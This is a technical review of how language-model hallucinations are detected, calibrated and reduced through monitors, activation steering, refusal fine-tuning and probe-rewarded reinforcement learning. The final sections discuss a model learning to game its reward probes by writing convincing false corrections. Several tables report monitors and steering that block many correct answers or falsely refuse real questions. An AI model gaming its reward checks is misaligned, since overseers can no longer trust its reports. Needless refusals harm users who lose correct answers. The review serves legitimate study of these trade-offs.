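Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Suppose six held-out answers, in order of increasing score, are correct, correct, hallucinated, correct, hallucinated and hallucinated. The third and fourth are out of order, so the method averages them, giving hallucination probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it overfits more easily than Platt scaling. In this example, it assigns probabilities of 0 and 1 based on only two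 answers each.

### What each detector's score means

An entity-recognition feature's activation starts at zero and has no upper limit, so an activation of 8 doesn't correspond to any probability. Recalibration could convert activations to probabilities, using labels that mark wrong answers rather than unknown names. But it would have to give the same probability to every name on which the feature is inactive. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature was inactive on 47% of the new songs that Ferrando and colleagues tried. Using the raw score before the feature's threshold is applied would avoid these ties.

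No published study appears to have measured how well calibrated an entity-recognition feature is as a hallucination detector. The closest work may be *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which removes selected SAE features and measures how the model's own accuracy and calibration change.

For ten samples, semantic entropy ranges from 0 to 2.30 nats. Dividing it by 2.30 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 but doesn't make it a probability, since ten identical wrong answers would still score 0. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, tested a rescaled version on seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also tested a method that groups the sampled answers by meaning, presents the groups to the model as a multiple-choice question, and uses the probability the model assigns to the option matching the original answer. The table gives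 the range of Brier scores across the models.

| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.167–0.240 | 0.247–0.350 |
| Rescaled semantic entropy | 0.094–0.158 | 0.193–0.258 |
| Multiple-choice self-assessment | 0.072–0.118 | 0.160–0.181 |

Rescaled semantic entropy had almost no value as a probability for the two Gemma models on Natural Questions. Its Brier scores were 0.246 and 0.258, close to the 0.25 that results from scoring every answer 0.5.

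The TriviaQA results also show that better ranking does not guarantee better calibration. In all seven models, the answer's probability had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy with eight extra samples (0.88–0.90 against 0.82–0.85), but a worse Brier score than the rescaled entropy. A likely reason is that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, which keeps the probability of any one wording low.

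Kossen and colleagues trained semantic-entropy probes to estimate the probability of high entropy. If a probe is well calibrated, a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the model's answers would vary widely. Converting this into the chance of an error requires correctness labels, which the method was designed to avoid.

A logistic probe trained on wrong answers has the right target, but weighting some tokens more heavily in training can still distort its scores. Obeso and colleagues initially gave tokens inside entities ten times the weight of other tokens. Suppose the same activations occur on 10 hallucinated tokens inside entities and on 100 tokens outside any entity. Only 9% of these tokens are hallucinated, but the weighting makes the two groups count equally, which pushes the probe's score towards 0.5.

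Later in training, the penalty depends only on the highest score in each entity, so the other tokens' scores don't have to match any frequency. The highest score in a whole answer also isn't the probability that the answer contains an error. If ten entities each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the highest calibrated score is 0.10, but the chance of at least one error is 65%. Obeso and colleagues evaluated their probes by AUROC and recall, not calibration.

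### Measured calibration of probes

Some probes are fairly well calibrated. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, found an ECE of about 0.01 to 0.15 for linear probes across seven datasets and three models. These probes estimate how often the model would answer a question correctly if it were sampled many times. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average,

Brier score for single answers = Brier score for expected accuracy + variance in correctness

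If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the ideal predicted probability of correctness is 0.7. That prediction has a Brier score of 0 against the model's expected accuracy, but an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 against single answers. No detector that reads only the question or the name can average below 0.21 on that question, however well calibrated it is.

Other probes are much less reliable. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*) trained probes on four chat models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to judge whether supplied answers to medical exam questions were correct. They had a language model rewrite each question and answer in four styles, and trained the probes only on the textbook style. The table gives average ECE.

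| Style | Raw scores | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |

Even the textbook scores were badly calibrated before correction. The probes had thousands of weights and only about 800 training answers, so they could easily fit the training data too confidently.

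Mishra and colleagues conclude that Platt scaling helps but is insufficient, because ECE stayed above the usual standard of 0.05 in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style. But each test used only about 100 answers. By a rough calculation, even a perfectly calibrated detector could have an ECE of around 0.1 with so few, because the share of correct answers in each bin varies by chance. The corrected probes may therefore be better calibrated than they look.

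The best threshold also varied widely by style. For Llama 3 8B, it was 0.64 for textbook answers, 0.97 for patient language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial language. But using 0.5 for every style lowered accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points compared with using the best threshold for each.

Recalibration can't fix a wrong ranking. On a question about p-values, one probe gave the wrong answer a 1.000 chance of being correct and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which reduced the overconfidence but still ranked the wrong answer higher.

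There is less evidence about calibration on new datasets. When Mishra and colleagues applied their probes to two other sets of medical questions, they measured only AUROC, which fell by 0.12 and 0.21. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on simple factual statements and tested them on multiple-choice and trivia questions. Of the four types of probe, one with Platt scaling was the best calibrated. Adding example questions to the prompt generally improved the probes' accuracy but often not their calibration.

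Cao and colleagues trained semantic-entropy and accuracy probes on TriviaQA and compared their Brier scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. A probe trained on the multiple-choice scores did about as well as the accuracy probe on TriviaQA and much better than both other probes on Natural Questions. However, the Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a probe separates right from wrong answers. No published study appears to report the expected calibration error (ECE) of a semantic-entropy probe or a long-text hallucination probe before and after a change of dataset.

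Work on other tasks suggests that a probe's calibration can deteriorate across domains even when it still ranks examples fairly well. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested an activation probe for compliance on 20 domains. After Platt scaling, its ECE was 0.023 within a domain and 0.156 across domains, though AUROC stayed at 0.79 or higher for every pair of domains. A threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain typically gave 7% in another, but more than 25% in the worst 5% of cases.

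Updating the model can have a similar effect. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), the false-positive rates of probes that flag harmful prompts shifted after routine updates, while AUROC barely changed. Resetting the threshold using prompts known to be harmless fixed the problem. The equivalent for a hallucination detector would be to reset the threshold using answers known to be correct.

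Sometimes a detector fails to rank hallucinations above correct text reliably, and adjusting its scale or threshold cannot fix that. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) describes a direction that had an AUROC of 0.943 on paired examples but only 0.477, about chance, on text the model generated.

### False alarms when hallucinations are rare

The share of flags that are false alarms can vary widely even when a threshold's recall and false-positive rate are stable. On LongFact, the adapter probe for Llama 3.3 70B caught 72% of hallucinated entities at a 10% false-positive rate. The table applies these rates to 1,000 entities.

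| Hallucinated entities | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 144 | 80 | 64% |
| 50 | 36 | 95 | 27% |

The probe ranks entities equally well in both rows, but the second has fewer hallucinations to catch and more correct entities to flag by mistake. To keep 64% of alarms correct with 50 hallucinations, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 2% without loss of recall. Hallucinations are probably rarer in ordinary use than on LongFact, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

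A change in the base rate also shifts the meaning of a calibrated score. Suppose a score of 0.8 was accurate when 20% of entities were hallucinated. If the rate falls to 5% and nothing else changes, the odds must be multiplied by

(0.05 / 0.95) / (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 0.21

The original odds of 4 to 1 become 0.84 to 1, so the correct probability is now 46%.

### How costs set the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a scoring rule for tests: a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability c of being correct then has an expected score of

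c − (1 − c) · t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its chance of being correct exceeds t.

| Points lost for an error | Answer if the chance of being correct is above | Abstain if the hallucination score is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.10 |

The last column assumes calibrated scores. Without them, a developer can try different thresholds on labelled answers and pick the one with the lowest total penalty. This works even if the scores aren't probabilities, but the developer has to repeat the search whenever the penalties change and collect new labels for new kinds of questions.

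Models also have their own thresholds. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that, without an explicit threshold, Gemma 27B is equally likely to answer or abstain at 38.6% confidence. That threshold would be right under the scoring rule if the penalty for an error were only 0.63 points. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trained a single model to follow different thresholds stated in the prompt. An outside monitor can apply a stricter threshold without retraining the model.

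### Stopping uncertain answers on SimpleQA

Obeso and colleagues tested such a monitor on SimpleQA's difficult questions, using adapter probes trained with the KL penalty. When any token's score passed the threshold, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with an abstention such as "I don't know".

Without monitoring, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and answered less than 30% of those correctly. Lowering the threshold made the system attempt fewer questions and answer a larger share of them correctly. The table shows the change for all five models at a threshold of 0.5. The last two columns are calculated from the attempt rates and accuracies.

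| Model | Questions attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | Errors removed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 83% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 86% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 80% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 87% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 87% | 71% |

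Obeso and colleagues estimate that meaningfully reducing hallucinations also loses about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for users who want both accuracy and helpfulness. The estimate fits the Llama and Mistral models, but the loss was larger for Gemma and Qwen.

Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Per 1,000 questions, it reduced Llama 3.3 70B's correct answers from 212 to 96 and its errors from 549 to 95. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. If an error loses 1 point, the monitor raises the total from −337 to about zero, a large improvement but no better than declining every question. If an error loses 3 points, the monitored system scores about −189, which is worse than declining every question. A stricter threshold might raise that score, but under this penalty the system would do better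 than declining everything only if more than 75% of the answers it keeps are correct.

The monitor also blocked 55% of the correct answers, far more than the 10% false-positive rate in the LongFact example. This may be partly because the threshold was stricter for this dataset, but the monitor also seems to be worse at ranking wrong answers above right ones. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, catching 83% of errors while blocking 55% of correct answers implies an AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.90 on LongFact. On questions this hard, the model's uncertainty may be high even when its answer is right.

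Bao and colleagues obtained a less severe trade-off between removing errors and keeping correct answers on TriviaQA. They sampled 20 answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that their probe rated more likely true than false. This kept 80% of the answers and raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, removing about 35% of the errors and 7% of the correct answers. The questions were easier and the filter much more lenient, so the comparison doesn't show that their probe is better.

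## Steering and training models to abstain

An outside monitor can stop a doubtful answer without changing the model. Researchers have also tried to make the model itself decline to answer, either by steering its activations while it runs or by training it on examples of refusals and corrections. Apart from Anthropic's work on Claude, the main experiments used open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

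### Adding and removing a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream:

new state = old state + α·d

The direction d has length 1, and α is the dose. Suppose the old state is (0, 5), d is (1, 0) and α is 10. Adding αd gives a new state of (10, 5). The dose is twice the length of the old state, so the new state points mostly along d, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. A push this large outweighs much of what the state contained before.

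Researchers can also stop a model from using a direction by removing it from the weights. They change every matrix W that writes into the residual stream:

new W = W − (W·dᵀ)·d

Removing d from the matrix subtracts each row's component along d. For example, if d = (1, 0), the row (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Afterwards, no layer can write anything along d, whatever the question. Removal doesn't force the activations to extreme values, as adding a large multiple of d can, but it disables anything else the model uses d for.

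### Making Gemma decline

Ferrando and colleagues tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities and counted the replies that contained common refusal phrases. They steered at the last token of the entity's name and at the markers that follow the question. They used a validation set to choose steering strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the norm of the model's hidden state at the steered layers. For comparison, they repeated the test with ten randomly chosen features at the same layer and strength.

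| Change to Gemma 2 2B | Refusals on unknown entities |
|---|---|
| Add the unknown-name direction | Nearly 100% for all four types of entity |
| Add the known-name direction | Slightly fewer than usual |
| Remove the unknown-name direction from the weights | Far fewer than usual |

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) learned these directions from the base model. Their effect on the chat model suggests that assistant training built refusal partly on a signal already present in the base model.

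Removing the direction is the more informative test of whether Gemma normally relies on it, because it doesn't require strong steering. The result seems to conflict with Che and Li's finding that changing the same feature within its natural range barely affected refusals. But they changed the feature's value at particular tokens, while removing the direction from the weights removes it at every token and layer. The model may be able to compensate for the smaller change.

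The model also responds erratically as the dose increases. When asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model invented an answer, Berlin. It declined to answer at doses of 200, 300 and 400. At 500 it began to describe Barnhorst as a soccer player, and at 600 it declined again. From 700 upwards, the replies began to include stray characters and a misspelt name. This is only one question, but 500 is within the range that Ferrando and colleagues used.

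Steering had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama already declined most questions about unknown entities without steering, so it was also tested on known entities. Adding the unknown-name direction raised its refusals and removing that direction lowered them, but adding the known-name direction did not lower them.

None of this is selective abstention. All 100 main questions were about unknown entities, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score. With the unknown-name direction added, Gemma also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. A system could add the direction only when a detector gives a high score, but its errors would then depend on the detector, as they do when an outside monitor stops the answer.

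### The angle between detecting and refusing

Steering would be straightforward if a direction that detects invented entities also caused refusals. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone and colleagues tested this on the same chat model by measuring the angle between a detection direction and one that produces refusals.

They chose tokens by hand and built both directions from those tokens' vectors in the model's output matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a token's vector to the final state makes the model more likely to write that token.

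| Direction | Average of the vectors for | Minus the average for |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This" | "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1" |
| Refusing | "No", "cannot", "doesn't", "I" | "The", "Yes", "is", "It" |

The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional state space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so these two are nearly perpendicular but slightly more alike than expected by chance.

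The choice of tokens may explain even this slight similarity. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" appears with opposite signs. If the vectors for different tokens were unrelated and equally long, the overlap alone would give

cos = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√0.4 · √0.5) ≈ 0.11

Galeone and colleagues found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 in four models from three families. They argue that this agreement across different vocabularies rules out an artefact of token selection, but they used the same token lists for every model, so the overlap would raise the cosine in all of them.

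They also computed a detecting direction without choosing any tokens, by subtracting the average activations for real entities from those for invented ones. Its cosine was −0.06 with the refusing direction and only 0.11 with the hand-picked detecting direction, although both detecting directions separate invented from real entities almost perfectly. Many different directions can evidently detect invented entities, so the angle between the detecting and refusing directions depends on which detecting direction is used.

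Steering can still work when the angle is large. For comparison, Galeone and colleagues steered the model's habit of wrapping JSON, a data format, in code markers. Adding one direction from the output matrix removed the markers from every reply, even though a direction computed from activations was nearly perpendicular to it, as with hallucination. They conclude that the angle does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered, and that researchers have to test this by adding a direction.

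### What happened when they steered

The results varied widely with the direction.

| Change to Gemma 2 2B | Result |
|---|---|
| Amplify an SAE feature for invented names up to 50 times | No change in refusals, two real answers lost |
| Add the detecting direction computed from activations | Fewer refusals |
| Add the hand-picked detecting direction | Fabrication on 100 invented entities fell from about 70% to 40%, with no false refusals on 50 real ones |

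The hand-picked direction partly worked. This is less surprising than the word "detecting" suggests, because the direction already promotes refusal to some extent. It raises the scores of "Unfortunately", "There" and "I", which are common first words in a refusal.

Galeone and colleagues then rotated it by an angle θ towards the refusing direction:

rotated direction = cos θ · (detecting direction) + sin θ · (part of the refusing direction perpendicular to it)

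The direction at 15 degrees has weights of 0.97 and 0.26. The researchers added it at layers 20 to 25 with a dose of 15 and tested it on 115 new questions. The obvious fakes have invented-sounding names, such as Karvistan, and the subtle fakes sound plausible, as in "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?"

| Questions | Measure | No steering | Rotated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious fakes (30) | Declined | 40% | 73% |
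| Subtle fakes (30) | Declined | 13% | 60% |
| Easy real questions (25) | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Obscure real questions (20) | Correct | 100% | 95% |
| Real places that sound invented (10) | Correct | 60% | 60% |

The steered model falsely refused one of the 55 real questions, which was about a painting by Hieronymus Bosch. At a dose of 10, it made no false refusals, but it declined only 33% of the subtle fakes.

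This is much closer to selective abstention than refusing everything, but the samples are small. The 60% is 18 of 30 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. One false refusal in 55 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. Gemma could also already answer most of the real questions, such as the capital of France, and a harder mix might produce more false refusals.

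The experiment doesn't show that the rotation helped, either. On these questions, Galeone and colleagues compared the rotated direction with no steering, not with the unrotated direction. In an earlier trial on 20 invented entities, the model declined to answer about 12 without steering, 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the 15-degree rotation. The one-question difference between the two directions is well within chance, as they acknowledge.

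Results in other models were mixed. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, steering with the direction raised refusals on invented entities from about 40% to 93%, with no false refusals on 15 real questions. Llama 3.2 1B already declined all the invented entities, and steering it the opposite way made it fabricate answers about 80% of them. Steering had little effect on Gemma 2 9B. Ferrando and colleagues also saw weaker effects in that model, so success on the 2-billion-parameter version may not carry over to larger ones.

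### Do the two Gemma studies conflict?

Of two SAE features active mainly on unfamiliar names, one made Gemma 2 2B decline almost everything, while the other had no effect on refusals even when amplified 50 times. But the two experiments differ in at least four ways.

| | Ferrando and colleagues | Galeone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they chose the feature | Separates known from unknown names across four types of entity | Active on invented names and not on real ones |
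| Layer | Near the middle of 26 layers | Layer 22 |
| Tokens steered | The end of the name and the markers after the question | The last token, as the model writes |
| Change | Add a fixed vector about twice the state's length | Multiply the feature's existing activation |

The feature's layer could matter a great deal. The attention heads that fetch facts in this model are at layers 18 and 20. A feature in the middle of the network can affect them, and later layers can turn the result into a refusal. Only a few layers come after layer 22, and they may not use a feature found at that layer.

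Multiplying an activation of zero also has no effect. The layer-22 feature was inactive on 12% of the invented names, so amplifying it could not have helped there. It was active on the other 88%, but amplifying it still produced no additional refusals.

The rotated direction works at layers 20 to 25 because it acts almost directly on the choice of the next word and needs little further processing. Galeone and colleagues put a dose of 15 at about a fifth of the state's length, but the total dose is larger because they added it at six layers in a row, and additions in the same direction accumulate in the residual stream.

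Dose could also explain why the rotated direction was selective and the unknown-name feature apparently wasn't. Suppose the model declines when its score for refusing exceeds its score for answering. Refusing might trail by 2 points for a subtle fake and by 8 for a familiar fact. A push of 3 points would then make the model decline only the fake, while a push of 10 would make it decline both. On this account, the push lowers the threshold for refusing by the same amount for every question, and the selectivity comes from a difference in scores that was already present. An easy test would be to add Ferrando and colleagues' direction at a range of smaller doses on questions about both known and unknown entities.

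When Galeone and colleagues removed the output of all attention heads from layer 17 onwards, refusals on invented entities rose from 60% to 75%. This offers some support for Ferrando and colleagues' proposal that a model declines to answer more often when it retrieves less about a name. However, the model still answered 95% of the real questions correctly without the heads at layers 18 and 20, so those heads can't be essential for recalling easy facts. The samples were also small, so the rise in refusals may be due to chance.

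### Refusal wording without refusal

Steering a model to begin a refusal may not make it finish one. Kazei measured the two effects separately in Qwen3-1.7B. He trained a probe to distinguish upcoming refusals from wrong answers, then added the probe's direction once, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its first word. He tested 30 questions that the model normally got wrong, 30 that it normally declined and 30 that it normally got right. The doses below are multiples of the hidden state's average norm, and negative doses steer away from refusal.

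| Normal outcome | What Kazei measured | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens with refusal wording | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Ends as a refusal | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Declined | Ends as a refusal | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct | Still correct | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

At a dose of 0.9, almost every wrong answer began like a refusal, but only 30% turned out to be refusals. When asked who directed the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), Qwen named Luis Llosa without steering. With steering, it began "As of 2024", as its refusals often do, but then named Miguel Ángel Martínez.

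At a dose of 0.9, the same push also made 30% of the correct answers wrong, so it added about as many errors as it removed. With 30 initially correct and 30 initially wrong answers, the total number of errors would go from 30 to between 27 and 30.

Kazei then forced the model's first word without changing its activations. Forcing "As" turned 37% of the wrong answers into refusals, and forcing "No" turned 27%. With only 30 questions, these figures are indistinguishable from the 30% that steering achieved. The simplest explanation is that steering affects the first word and the model then continues as it would after any such opening.

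Steering a model away from refusal doesn't uncover hidden knowledge. At the greatest strength tested, Qwen gave wrong answers to 77% of the questions it normally declined. Kazei also steered along a direction from a correctness probe. At the greatest strength, this corrected 17% of wrong answers, but steering the opposite way corrected the same share, so the effect came from disturbing the model, not from the direction.

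### One feature at half the dose

The feature that promotes the word "As" in Qwen produced refusal openings at a smaller dose than the probe's direction did. It changed the first word on all 30 wrong answers at a dose of 750, about 0.46 times the state's length, while the probe's direction needed 1,500 to reach 97%. Kazei also compared the two with a direction optimized to produce refusal openings, using 201 other wrong answers.

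| Dose (multiple of state's length) | Probe direction | SAE feature | Optimized direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 22% | 40% | 54% |
| 0.30 | 35% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.46 | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.91 | 92% | 100% | 100% |

These percentages are based on first words only. The feature's rate of complete refusals was 30% at a dose of 750 and 27% at 1,500, no higher than the probe's.

The feature's advantage over the probe shouldn't count in favour of entity-recognition features, because this feature responds to the upcoming word "As", not to unfamiliar names. The probe was trained to separate refusals from wrong answers, so it could use cues that distinguish them but don't affect the next word, whereas the feature is tied more directly to that word.

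The probe direction that Kazei used for steering has a cosine of 0.25 with the feature's direction, so the two are about 76 degrees apart, but both produce refusal openings. This is further evidence that a large angle between two directions doesn't mean they have different effects.

Gemma 2 2B completed more of its refusals, but mainly under extremely large pushes. A push along the refusal direction about six times the state's length turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals. An equally large push in the opposite direction also turned 40% of them into refusals and produced stray words in Cyrillic script and French, which suggests that pushes this large work partly by disrupting the model. Pushes of 0.3 and 0.9 times the state's length along the refusal direction converted 30% and 40% of wrong answers, compared with 3–20% for random directions.

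The Llama 3.2 3B test was less informative because only 12 of the questions had wrong answers that steering could turn into refusals, and because strong steering had similar effects in either direction.

### Training on examples of refusal

Fine-tuning permanently changes the weights, so the model can learn to decline some questions and answer others. Cheang and colleagues tested whether this works equally well for associated hallucinations, which draw on what the model has learned about the subject, and unassociated ones, which do not.

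They trained Llama 3 8B in two runs. Each run used 1,000 questions the model had answered wrongly, each paired with one of ten standard refusals, and 1,000 it had answered correctly, each paired with its original answer. The wrong answers were all unassociated in one run and all associated in the other. They then tested the model from each run on 200 new questions of each kind and counted the replies that matched a standard refusal.

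| Errors used in training | Refuses unassociated errors | Refuses associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% |

The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it refused associated errors no more often than correct answers.

The training still helps overall, because most of Llama's errors in this dataset are unassociated. If the test rates held across all 12,293 questions, the training would remove about 73% of the errors and lose 29.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy on attempted questions would rise from 29% to 51%. Associated errors would make up 43% of the remaining errors, up from 16% before training, so the remaining errors would be harder to detect on average.

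The outside monitor that Obeso and colleagues tested on Llama 3.3 70B produced a similar rise in accuracy, removing 83% of the errors and 55% of the correct answers. The refusal training looks somewhat better on these numbers, but its task was easier because Cheang and colleagues trained and tested on the same few types of question, such as a person's father or date of birth. The monitor was tested on SimpleQA's varied questions without having been trained on them.

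Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of error to how similar the activations are within each kind. At layer 25, the last-token activations for different unassociated errors have an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, so a model can learn one pattern and apply it to new cases. For associated errors and correct answers, the average is about 0.2. Each associated error depends on the particular subject, so the model has less to generalize from.

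The diversity of the associated errors is a plausible explanation, but it may not be the main obstacle. These errors also overlap with correct answers, so any rule that refuses them will tend to refuse correct answers too. A larger and more varied training set might help with the diversity but would not remove the overlap. Training on both kinds of error together might also give a different result, but these two runs did not test that.

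### Rewarding corrections with probes

Refusing a whole question makes little sense when most of the claims in a long answer are right. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire instead trained Gemma 3 12B to correct or withdraw individual claims. The title uses "features" in a broad sense, since the signals come from trained probes rather than an SAE.

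The method has four stages.

1. One probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends, and another estimates whether the claim is a hallucination.
2. When the second probe's score is high enough, the model gets a separate prompt about the claim. It can maintain the claim, correct it or retract it, and it writes a short passage to do so.
3. Two further probes score these passages, one for corrections and the other for retractions. They learned from grades by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had access to web search.
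4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that it writes passages with higher rewards.

The original Gemma also scores each passage for whether it is readable and on topic, and the reward is the product of the scores:

reward = probe score × readability × relevance

A correction's reward is the product of its probe, readability and relevance scores, so nonsense gets a low reward even if the probe scores it highly. For example, scores of 0.8, 1 and 0.5 would give a reward of 0.4.

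Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the model could learn to retract everything. Prasad and colleagues therefore added a constraint that steers it towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Before training, by contrast, Gemma kept 39% of the claims that Gemini had found to be unsupported, even when told that they might be hallucinations.

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

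### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. For each flagged claim, the trained model wrote 32 possible passages. The system chose the most common action among them, then the passage with the highest probe score for that action. For an answer with 15 unsupported claims, which is about Gemma's average, a 58% reduction would leave about 6.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
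|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Seeing earlier corrections makes the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve false claims | 13 |

The largest part of the reduction comes from inserting corrections into the answer while the model is still writing it. When Prasad and colleagues kept the corrections separate from the answer, the total reduction was 31%. The untrained model achieved a similar reduction with the same monitoring and its corrections inserted. About half the benefit is therefore available without reinforcement learning, and training contributes only 10 points when the answers aren't monitored.

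The system also dealt successfully with only about a third of the trained model's hallucinations. The probes caught 56% of them. Of those caught, the model properly corrected 22%, retracted 36%, and mishandled the remaining 42%.

The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer without inserted corrections and 59.1 with them, compared with 63.6 before training, so its errors did not fall simply because it made fewer claims. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. In rare cases, repeated corrections caused the rest of an answer to degenerate.

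The same Gemini pipeline supplied the training labels and measured the final hallucination rate. If Gemini wrongly rejects certain obscure details, the model could lower its measured rate by avoiding or retracting them. Prasad and colleagues checked examples by hand, but a different grader would give a more independent test.

### Did the probes stay reliable?

Training a model against a probe can ruin the probe, because the model may learn to get high scores without improving its answers. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the passages the trained model wrote. The trained model could therefore raise its reward only by changing its text, not by changing its own activations. They also never rewarded it for low scores on the probes that detect hallucinations.

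The reward probes still worked after training. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among 32 passages, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained one. The shares of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same in both cases. A deployed system could therefore run the probes on the trained model without also keeping the original in memory.

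The probes that find hallucinations also remained usable on the trained model. With corrections inserted, 85% of their alarms were correct and they caught 56% of hallucinations. Without corrections, 88% of their alarms were correct and they caught 61%. Their AUROC of 0.94 on the model before training came from an easier test, so it can't be used to measure how much accuracy the probes lost, if any.

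Even with a frozen copy, the trained model could learn to write convincing false corrections that score highly on both models' activations. Checks using Gemini's web search showed that the share of successful corrections rose during training, so this was not the main effect over the experiment's 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues caution that longer training could change that.
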